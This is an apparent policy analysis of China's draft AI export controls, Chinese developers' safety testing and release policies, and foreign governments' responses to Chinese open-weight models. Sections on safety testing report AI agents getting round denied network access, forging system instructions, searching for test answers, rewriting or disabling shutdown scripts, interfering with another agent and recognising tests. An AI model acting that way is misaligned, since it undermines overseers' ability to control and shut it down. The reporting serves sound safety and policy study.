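Some companies welcome having a procedure at all. In Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the founder of a Chinese startup with business customers abroad said that smaller firms had previously had to guess what was allowed and had held back to be safe. A securities analyst said that foreign customers had also worried about the legal position of Chinese models. Both were reacting to two successful registrations by well-known companies, so it is not yet clear whether a firm with fewer contacts in Beijing will get the same treatment.

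### Security, know-how or leverage

MOFCOM presents the draft mainly as a security measure. Its spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious entities might use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and said that China wanted AI to remain under human control. The draft's ban on technology for writing malicious code supports this explanation. The ban also seems to have had an effect already, since Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models after the proposal came out.

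Security is a much weaker explanation for the controls on large models. A model's popularity has little to do with whether it can help an attacker, and an automatic licence doesn't involve a safety test. Even in cybersecurity, the categories may be hard to apply. The draft restricts AI that finds security flaws and prohibits AI that writes malicious code against sensitive systems, but a strong general model may do both. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the purpose a company designed the technology for may matter, in which case a general model might escape the prohibition even if it was better at hacking than a specialised tool.

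The second explanation is that Beijing wants to keep valuable know-how at home. This fits the entries on AI chip design, memory chips and the software that links more than 10,000 AI chips in a cluster. It also fits the requirement to register when a technology passes into foreign control. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. In ChinaTalk's view, the new rule would let officials use export controls to stop a similar sale, even if the company had moved abroad.

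But a government mainly concerned with protecting know-how wouldn't make open release one of the easiest exports, because foreign competitors can study a published model's weights and architecture for free. That concern better explains why the draft also covers what laboratories keep private, such as training code and unpublished checkpoints.

ChinaTalk also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". Chinese officials may therefore not see intellectual property and national security as competing explanations.

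Others think the main purpose is leverage over foreign countries. They have good reason to suspect this, because the catalogue's recent listings have mostly been technologies that other countries need from China, such as those for processing rare earths, according to ChinaTalk. Colville points out that MOFCOM disrupted rare-earth supplies in 2025 by issuing ordinary licences slowly. He expects open release of AI models to continue much as before, with officials monitoring exports rather than blocking them, but he thinks the ministries have given themselves a way to delay or stop the best Chinese models later. Thorbecke reads the proposal similarly.

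One detail in MOFCOM's statement supports the leverage explanation. The ministry says the measures aren't aimed at any country, but it promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has no Western founding members. If automatic licences work as promised, this preference gives members little benefit for models that anyone can download. It would become valuable if Beijing later made open release harder and gave members private access to the weights.

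Still, restricting exports of models would give China less leverage than restricting rare earths, because factories must keep ordering magnets, while companies keep the weights they have already downloaded.

For open weights, Colville's view that the draft is mostly a monitoring system seems the most convincing. Registration lets officials see who is exporting what before they decide how strict to be. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which MOFCOM had imposed registration while still consulting on the list. According to the state-media account, lawyers who compared the October text with a draft from some months earlier found that officials had adopted several of the companies' suggestions. MOFCOM seems more likely to be trying to keep its options open without damaging an industry it wants to promote than preparing to cut off foreigners soon.

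The consultation closed on November 15, and the government doesn't appear to have issued a final rule since. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the changes as a proposal on December 3. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register but don't need the new licences.

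The most important missing detail is how an automatic licence would work. China has used such licences for imports of goods since 2004, usually with a wait of ten working days, but Colville found no established procedure for exports of technology. A two-week wait would hardly affect a developer that spends months on a model. But if officials could extend the wait or request more information at will, the licence would not be automatic in practice.

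## What Chinese developers do about safety before release

MOFCOM's proposed automatic licence involves no safety test, and China's binding AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public. Whether anyone checks a Chinese model for dangerous abilities before its weights go online therefore depends mainly on its developer. Most developers have published very little about how they check, although several began to say more in autumn 2026.

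### What the companies have published

In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which it described as slightly behind the best American models. The document that came with the model mentioned no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called this "extremely irresponsible" if the company had skipped them. It added that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results.

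The same week, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework. It gave every Chinese company it graded some form of D, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, though no company scored above a C. The reviewers gave the Chinese companies credit for following binding national rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents.

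In October 2026, the American research firm SemiAnalysis reported on safety disclosure for 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result, and only nine had one by launch day.

The firm searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. According to Arab48, the firm counted any figure or substantive finding about a named model on subjects such as harmful answers, privacy or dangerous abilities. It didn't count general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety, and it didn't apply a flagship model's results to the smaller versions. Alibaba's Qwen3 came in eight sizes, so under this rule a thorough test of only the largest would have left the other seven without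 a result.

The 3.6% figure therefore makes the record look somewhat worse than it is for the models that matter most. Many of the 857 were also too weak to be dangerous, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. More worryingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous abilities in all three of cyber, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for at least some of their major models.

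### Tests that stay private

In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that DeepSeek had assessed its models internally for frontier risks and hadn't announced the results. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance, offered a reason for not publishing in Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. She said American companies publish risk reports partly because these help them raise money, while a Chinese company that calls its own model risky may have trouble with regulators and investors.

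DeepSeek published some results that month in a paper in *Nature*. It rated R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 the most vulnerable of the models it tested, because anyone who downloads them can remove the external safeguards. It advised developers who use open models to add "comparable risk control measures", according to tech360.tv. This advice was useful, but it came eight months after R1's release.

Chinese institutes test the models too. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, released evaluations of two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk and four as lower risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute omits model names from most of its results, so customers may not be able to tell which models it found risky.

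The companies are sometimes franker in their technical papers about what went wrong during training. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville found that Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek had reported AI agents using network access to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek disclosed the most and MiniMax the least. DeepSeek's agent reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another channel after the company had denied it access, tried to forge system instructions, and brought down internal systems. None of the papers reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking another organisation.

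Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public, and the government can influence what they choose to publish. Z.ai kept a public list of security flaws found by GLM-5.3 and said the flaws were already known. It later took the list down and now says it will publish findings through state databases.

A private test can still protect people if it stops a developer from releasing a dangerous model. But outsiders can't tell how hard the testers tried, or whether any result would have stopped the release.

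### Models with less offensive training

In autumn 2026 several companies began to describe what they had left out of their models. Tencent released Hy4 on November 4 and said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws. It filtered out material on building exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*.

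Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 gave hackers more help or made harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. The company also had two outside firms review the model. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent promised to publish the weights later, along with a report on its safety tests. Publishing the weights later is sensible because Tencent can still change its mind until then.

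Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but filtering may have achieved little. Moonshot says that removing dangerous material from the training data lowered the model's cyber ability by 9.5 percentage points. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the model still scored 81 on the company's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 33 for its predecessor. If both figures refer to the same benchmark, an unfiltered model would have scored about 90, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot attributes much of the remaining improvement to better programming data in general.

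The reported reduction in the offensive abilities of Moonshot's model is relative to what they would have been without filtering. The model is still much stronger than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis gave it the highest cyber scores of any open-weight model and found that it refused none of the questions on safety grounds. On one important benchmark, it scored within three points of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Moonshot argues that publishing such a model gives more people access to good defences.

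Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. This keeps the weights from anyone who would remove the model's safeguards, though Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep customers on its own servers.

Even careful testing can miss rare faults. The research firm Cohere Labs found that a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to upload a line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Other security companies reproduced the behaviour and thought it was more likely an accident of training than a backdoor. A tester would need to run about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000.

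### Two tests of shutdown

DeepSeek has given outside evaluators the most freedom to publish their findings. It paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, to evaluate the August version of V4 Pro and agreed not to change or block the results, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Concordia reported in late November 2026 that the August version was substantially safer than the April one and had only limited ability to copy itself or deceive people.

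In some tests, DeepSeek's model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The filters don't come with the weights, so testing only DeepSeek's own service would have badly understated the problem for people who download the model.

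In a separate study, Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety company, found a similar figure for a different model. V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after being warned that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. DeepSeek didn't fund the study, and Fangcun tested the model through the same public service that any customer uses.

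The drop to 2% suggests that the model was mostly pursuing its task past the point where it should have stopped. Fangcun's researchers give the same explanation, writing that the "drive to finish the job can still override caution". A company that runs the model can easily reduce the risk by adding a clear instruction, but it shouldn't rely on that alone, because in another test the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory despite instructions not to interfere.

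Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*) that the findings reflected problems common to large models rather than faults specific to DeepSeek.

Both studies measured behaviour in artificial situations, and Fangcun warned that its model often appeared to recognise them as tests. In an earlier study, V4 Pro scored 17% on a measure of this, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly 80%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so its models may recognise tests more often as they improve.

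### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek previously wrote in a document about its training methods that "we publicly release all model weights" under the MIT License. But on December 3, 2026, about a week after Concordia's results came out, it published a 12-page policy summary that makes the release of its strongest future models conditional.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, then assigns a level. The Chinese technology site IT之家 and ChinaTechNews describe the levels as follows.

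| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without server filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | No release unless a red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; committee approval |

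A red line is a level of danger that the company considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the model's distance from that line. DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. That framework also uses "yellow lines" as early warnings before a model reaches a red line.

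DeepSeek's AI risk management policy requires an ethics committee of at least seven people to approve any open release at L2 or L3. The committee may include outside experts, and DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. The team that tests a model must be independent of the team that manages its release. Approval for DeepSeek's hosted service doesn't count as approval to publish the weights.

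### A model that is ordinary except at hacking

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model and scores it out of 100 in each area. The scores are invented to illustrate how the levels work, as DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 80 | 62 | 78 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
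| Manipulation | 56 | 55 | 72 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 36 | 48 | 65 | L1 |
| Average | 53 | 54 | 71 | |

DeepSeek assesses each area of a model's ability separately, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The model's cyber score puts it at L3, so DeepSeek must withhold the weights unless it can document a safety margin. A policy based on overall ability would let DeepSeek publish the model under standard procedures, because its average score is slightly below that of an open model already available for download.

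If DeepSeek can't reduce a model's risk enough to publish it, it may delay the release, publish a different version or restrict some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It could still offer the full model through its own service. If retraining cut the model's cyber score to 70, the model would fall to L2, and DeepSeek could publish it after meeting the conditions for that level.

This is a better design than one based on overall scores or on computing power.

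### Levels that move with the competition

The main weakness is that the levels depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek doesn't release the model described above, and a few months later a rival publishes an open model that scores 82 in cyber. DeepSeek's model hasn't changed, but its cyber rating falls from L3 to L1, and its hacking ability no longer requires a red-line analysis.

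This has partly happened already. Now that Moonshot has published K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek can treat any model that is worse at hacking than K3.1 Pro as L1 in that area. Moonshot decided to publish without any input from DeepSeek or its committee.

A reasonable argument for relative levels is that withholding a model does little good when attackers can download a stronger one. But if every developer follows the same rule, the "boiling frog" problem returns. A fixed red line would prevent this if it applied to every model, but DeepSeek's policy applies it only from L2 upwards.

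The tests may also understate the risk. DeepSeek plans to switch off the filters on its servers during testing, which is a real improvement on testing the chatbot that customers see, but refusals trained into the weights would still make the model look safer than it is. Neither ChinaTechNews nor Exame describes a worst-case test in DeepSeek's policy like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b.

Much also depends on DeepSeek's own judgement. According to Actualno, the company says its red lines rest mainly on expert opinion and a still-developing international discussion. That is honest, since nobody has agreed on precise limits, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to conclude that a safety margin exists, because customers who need to run a model on their own machines could switch to Alibaba or Moonshot if it withheld the weights.

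Outsiders will be able to check only part of the process. DeepSeek must now state in its model cards which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish, so releasing a model without mentioning safety tests, as it did with V3.2, would break its own policy. But it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, even for an L3 model. To decide whether to trust such a model, outsiders would have to test the weights themselves once they were public.

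## What governments outside China have done and could do

Governments outside China can control what their own agencies buy, what companies on their territory may do, and which goods leave the country, but they cannot make DeepSeek keep to its new release policy. The United States has considered more of these controls than any other country, but its binding limits on using Chinese models still apply only to government systems and contract work.

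### Bans in government systems

On October 20, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. The department had issued it on July 24 under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order as also covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

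That should cover an American company's document tool that runs on DeepSeek's weights, even if the data never leaves Virginia. It's less clear whether it covers a product whose programmers only used DeepSeek to write some of the code.

The department's reasons apply much more to DeepSeek's own service than to the weights. It cites servers in China, the personal data DeepSeek collects from account holders, and the Chinese government's access to companies' systems. It also says the models themselves may contain malware or other flaws, but the research it cites for this found security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

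Agencies had 60 days from the date of the order to ask for an exception. Counting from July 24, the deadline was September 22, four weeks before the public could read the order. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued separate orders for the systems they oversee. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that those orders give no reasons and that the civilian order is broader.

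The Commerce Department and the Navy had already barred DeepSeek from government devices, and New York, Tennessee and Virginia had restricted its use by government staff, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

The order's main gap is that it names only one developer. An agency can comply fully by replacing DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen, even though any concern about what Chinese law can make a developer do applies to both companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Yet a US government website has used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

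New purchasing terms may narrow the gap a little. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, put an AI clause into effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a main contractor needn't pass down the clause's foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose developers publish code and data as well as weights. The exemption doesn't cover models released with weights alone, which include most Chinese ones. The clause applies to AI the government buys, but generally not to AI that contractors use internally.

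### The Entity List

A US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department never published the entry. Reuters reported in June 2026 that officials were holding off on listing more than 100 approved companies because they feared escalating tensions with Beijing. By then, Commerce had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, its longest pause in over a decade.

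On November 23 the United States blacklisted the cloud company Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. The decision was about access to chips, and Alibaba says it was a mistake.

A listing restricts what a company can get from the United States. Officials presume that they will refuse its suppliers a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. When someone in Texas downloads a DeepSeek model, however, the technology moves from China to the United States.

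| Dealing with a listed developer | Does the listing block it? |
|---|---|
| Selling it Nvidia chips | Yes, without a licence |
| Sending it unpublished American software | Yes, without a licence |
| Downloading its published weights | No |
| Paying it a share of hosting revenue | Not by itself |

Z.ai, for example, has been on the list since January 2025 under its former name, Zhipu, and has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. When Hugging Face needed help with the attack on its network in July, it could use a listed company's model without breaking the rules. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that the developer of such a capable hacking model was already listed. The listing may still have limited Z.ai, which might have built a stronger model with more American chips, but it does not restrict who can download the models Z.ai publishes.

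### Why published weights fall outside export law

American export rules don't apply to most software and technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing it. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing, so Meta needs no export licence to release a model's weights, even though people in Beijing or Moscow can download them.

The exclusion is partly practical, since officials can't license everyone who reads a published book. It also protects free speech. In a 2000 encryption case, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether it also protects model weights, which are billions of numbers that people can't read.

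In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control weights for the first time. Its rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. Like China's draft, it would have treated a private sale of weights more strictly than an open release. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion. It did so in 2020 for files used to 3D-print guns, so those files remain under export control even when posted online. A similar rule for model weights, if courts upheld it, could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model.

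A US export rule would do far less about Chinese models. A company that uploads weights in Hangzhou to a Chinese website isn't exporting anything from the United States. The rule might stop Hugging Face from sending copies abroad from American servers, but an American who downloads a copy in the United States isn't exporting it. Keeping foreign technology out takes a different kind of law, such as the one the Commerce Department used against Kaspersky. Hess (2026) reports in *US still pinning down AI approach* that in August the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models despite protests from Nvidia and others.

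### Liability for hosts

A draft order would make American companies liable for security breaches involving the Chinese models they host. It is not known to have gone beyond the draft stage.

Suppose a cloud company earns $10 million a year from offering Kimi K3 and fears a breach that would cost it $500 million. If it thinks the chance of a breach is 1% a year, the expected cost is $5 million and the model is still worth offering. At 3%, the expected cost is $15 million, and the company should drop the model. Nobody can measure the chance of a hidden backdoor precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%, so a cautious company would probably drop the model, especially if it could sell an American one instead.

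The effect of such a rule would depend on its wording. Holding hosts liable only if they had failed to test a model would give them a reason to test, which few of them seem to do now. Automatic liability would give careful hosts no protection, so their safest course would be to stop offering Chinese models. The word "involving" is also vague. If a hostile email hijacks a customer's agent, for example, the fault may lie with the customer for giving the agent access to the password store. A president usually can't create a right to sue by executive order, so a broad version would probably need an act of Congress.

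Liability would affect the hosts that most users of large models depend on, but not people who run the weights themselves. It could make data risks worse, because a customer whose American host drops a DeepSeek model can open an account with DeepSeek, whose servers are in China.

### Disclosure of Chinese models

The US Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a November Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Officials hope to discourage use of these models without imposing a restriction that would anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear at the time of the report whether the idea was gaining support.

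A website notice disclosing the use of Chinese models would put more pressure on companies with a public brand than on, for example, a firm that sells warehouse software. The notice could also mislead people. Airbnb runs its Chinese models through approved hosts in the United States, but its notice would be the same as that of an app that sends every question to China. It would be more useful to tell customers where their data goes, as Fedasiuk proposes.

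The House chairmen propose a different kind of disclosure, an AI bill of materials, similar to a list of ingredients. A supplier would tell its customers which models and other components its product contains, including any model it used to build its own. If researchers then found a backdoor in one version of Qwen, a power company could check within minutes whether it was affected. One dishonest supplier in the chain could make the list wrong, though a model's own files sometimes reveal its origin, as Rakuten's did.

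### Sanctions over distillation

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga had proposed a bill that would make the government identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider penalties, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Some penalties would come through the Entity List and others through a 1977 law on economic emergencies.

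The 1977 law is much stronger than the Entity List, because it lets the president freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with the company. Using it against Moonshot would stop an American host from sharing revenue with Moonshot, which the Entity List would allow.

By November, officials had not punished any Chinese AI developer over distillation. The State Department did sanction five Chinese entities in October over alleged theft of AI trade secrets. They included a startup founded by former Google engineer Linwei Ding and a venture capital firm that had funded it. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* notes that Ding was found guilty in January, though the conviction was partly overturned in August. In a theft case, a prosecutor can show a court the files an engineer took, whereas evidence of distillation is mostly in the logs of the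 American company making the accusation.

Sanctions might also fail to stop free downloads. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 doesn't let the president block trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exception when they halted the first attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody has tested in court whether the exception covers model weights. Big companies would probably stop using a sanctioned developer's models anyway, on their lawyers' advice.

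Sanctions would do the most harm to developers such as Moonshot that ask large users to sign an agreement. A developer that releases everything under the MIT licence has no such contracts for sanctions to break, so sanctions could push Chinese developers towards releasing models with fewer conditions.

### Support for American open models

The House chairmen also want a national programme to build better American open-weight models. It would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training, with federal agencies as customers. Uren, who found the report's account of the risks unconvincing, calls the programme one of the report's best ideas, but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against letting competitors train on their models' answers. The chairmen also suggest a government-run contest.

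The US government's interest in open-weight AI has been uneven. In August the White House left it off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress the next month.

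The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress give big AI laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. To qualify, a laboratory would have to promise to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which they can't do now.

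The institute admits that such a model must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so valuable that its release hurts the laboratory. Few models are likely to meet all three conditions, because the best Chinese open model is only about three months behind the frontier. A laboratory that opened its models a year after launch would be offering a model roughly nine months behind what people can already download. To compete, it would have to give away a model it had been selling for only a few months.

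American open-weight alternatives to Chinese models would reach users whom no ban can reach, including companies in Kenya or Brazil that choose models on price and quality. They would not stop criminals, who could download the American models too.

### The chairmen's twelve recommendations

Most of these ideas appear in some form among the House report's 12 recommendations. The fullest accounts are in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* and the article by Smalley. Arranged by purpose, the main proposals are:

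| Purpose | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Offer an alternative | The national open-weight programme; easier access to American technology abroad |
| Find Chinese models | A standard for recording a model's origin; the AI bill of materials; systematic testing of Chinese models |
| Keep them out of sensitive places | Bans in federal systems and contract work; removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure; no federal cybersecurity grants to buy them |
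| Deal with attacks | A channel for intelligence on AI threats; incident reporting through the cybersecurity agency CISA; an independent board to investigate serious cases |
| Stop copying | Tougher action on unauthorised distillation; scrutiny of American firms that sell training data to Chinese laboratories |
| Work with allies | Common standards |

The proposed federal ban would stop agencies from swapping DeepSeek for Qwen, which they can do now. The proposals for finding models and investigating attacks would be useful wherever a model came from. The proposal on critical infrastructure is harder to carry out, because private companies own much of that infrastructure and the DHS order gives no power over them. Denying grants would influence a small water company that needs the money, but not a large bank.

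None of this is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the two Republican chairmen will lose their posts in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Members of both parties support limits on Chinese technology, but the new majority has so far promised mainly to investigate Nvidia and the administration's approvals of chip sales.

### The European Union

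The EU's AI Act applies the same rules to AI developers wherever they are based. Since August 2025, any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has had to write technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

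Developers lose the EU AI Act's open-source exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. They must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, falls below the line. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active weights, would have crossed it after

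10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

or 16 trillion. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for its much smaller Kimi K2 in 2025, so K3 is very probably above the line. It might not have qualified for the exemption anyway. The European Commission's guidelines require a licence that is free in more than name, and K3's makes large hosts negotiate separately.

Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the new training used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For R1, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take eight Nvidia H100 chips about 13 years.

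Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model from the market. Moonshot and Alibaba want European customers, which gives the Commission some influence over them. It would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese laboratory with no European business, and an order to withdraw a model can't remove copies that people already have.

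The EU's AI Act requires the developer, the only party able to act in time, to test a model before releasing it. No American law requires this of Chinese developers. The success of the EU's approach depends on whether Chinese developers will comply to keep access to the European market.

### Japan, India and other countries

Most other governments have acted against DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, but have not restricted the model weights. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems within days. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app that February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data.

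India made the clearest distinction between where a model comes from and where it runs, treating the server's location as the problem. In January 2025, its finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because either could expose confidential papers. The same week, its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

Japan's privacy regulator warned users in February 2025 that DeepSeek stored their data in China. But the AI law Japan passed that May is mainly meant to encourage development and has no penalties for releasing or using a model. The government also later helped fund Rakuten's DeepSeek-based model.

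These choices suit countries that have no frontier laboratory to protect and don't want to depend entirely on American ones. They also limit what the US government could achieve alone, because hosts in Mumbai would still sell access to a model that American hosts had dropped.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could agree

Xi Jinping's summit at the White House began on September 24, 2026. That day, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what to do about open-weight models had received "surprisingly little attention" despite a month of discussion about AI safety.

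The US and Chinese governments have an AI dialogue. In October, China's commerce ministry said that the order banning purchases from DeepSeek disregarded what the two countries' leaders had agreed, and urged Washington to use the dialogue instead, according to The Korea Times. Beijing treated the ban as a diplomatic matter, so it would probably expect the United States to lift some restrictions in return for any limit on releasing open-weight models.

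An agreement with China to limit how dangerous open-weight models can be would be unusually easy to check. Arms-control inspectors have to look for things that governments hide, but open-weight models are public, so each side could download the other's models, remove the refusals and test them. The hard part would be agreeing on the limit. China's draft ban on exporting technology for writing malicious code suggests some common ground, and neither country would gain from making biological weapons easier to build.

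If the United States and China agreed to withhold some open-weight models, Washington would find it harder to keep the promise. Beijing can tell Alibaba not to publish, but an American president has no clear legal power to stop Meta, since US export law doesn't cover published weights. Congress would have to act first. China would be giving up the most, because its developers publish the strongest open models, and Beijing would want something in return. The obvious concession is easier access to chips, but Congress is trying to tighten the chip controls. Developers in other countries could also publish the kinds of models the two had agreed to withhold, though few are close enough to the frontier to do so soon.

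An agreement not to publish models that give substantial help with biological weapons seems possible, but a broader limit on how capable open models can be seems unlikely while China leads in them.

A channel for warning each other about AI incidents would require much less of either side, and it could still affect a release. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service 11 days before it published the weights, and the British and American testers reported their results four days before publication. If they had found something alarming, American officials could have used such a channel to tell Beijing, which had the power to stop the upload. Chinese officials would have to believe that the warning wasn't a trick to hold back a competitor, so it would help if the Americans had already been frank about incidents at their own companies.

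### Three users

The policy tools have very different effects on a hospital that runs a small model itself, a federal contractor that uses a hosted model, and a criminal who runs one on rented machines.

| Tool | Hospital | Federal contractor | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in government systems | Only in a federal hospital | Yes, for DeepSeek | No effect |
| Entity List | No effect on its copy | No effect on its access | No effect |
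| Liability for hosts | No effect | Its host may drop the model | No effect |
| Disclosure | Possibly | Possibly | Ignores it |
| Sanctions | Keeps its copy | Its host may drop the model | Ignores them |
| Better American models | Can switch cheaply | Can switch cheaply | Gains another model |
| Limit on future releases | Fewer new versions | Fewer new versions | Fewer new abilities |

Suppose an American hospital summarises doctors' notes with one of the small Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on R1's answers. It runs the model on a computer with no internet connection, so no patient's record can reach China. A private hospital can keep using the model. A veterans' hospital belongs to a federal agency, so it must remove the model or get an exception, but it could install Alibaba's original Qwen on the same computer. The chairmen's proposals would prevent it from doing so, and might also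 apply to the private hospital if officials decided that summarising notes was a sensitive function. The accuracy of the summaries matters most to the patients, and only testing can measure it.

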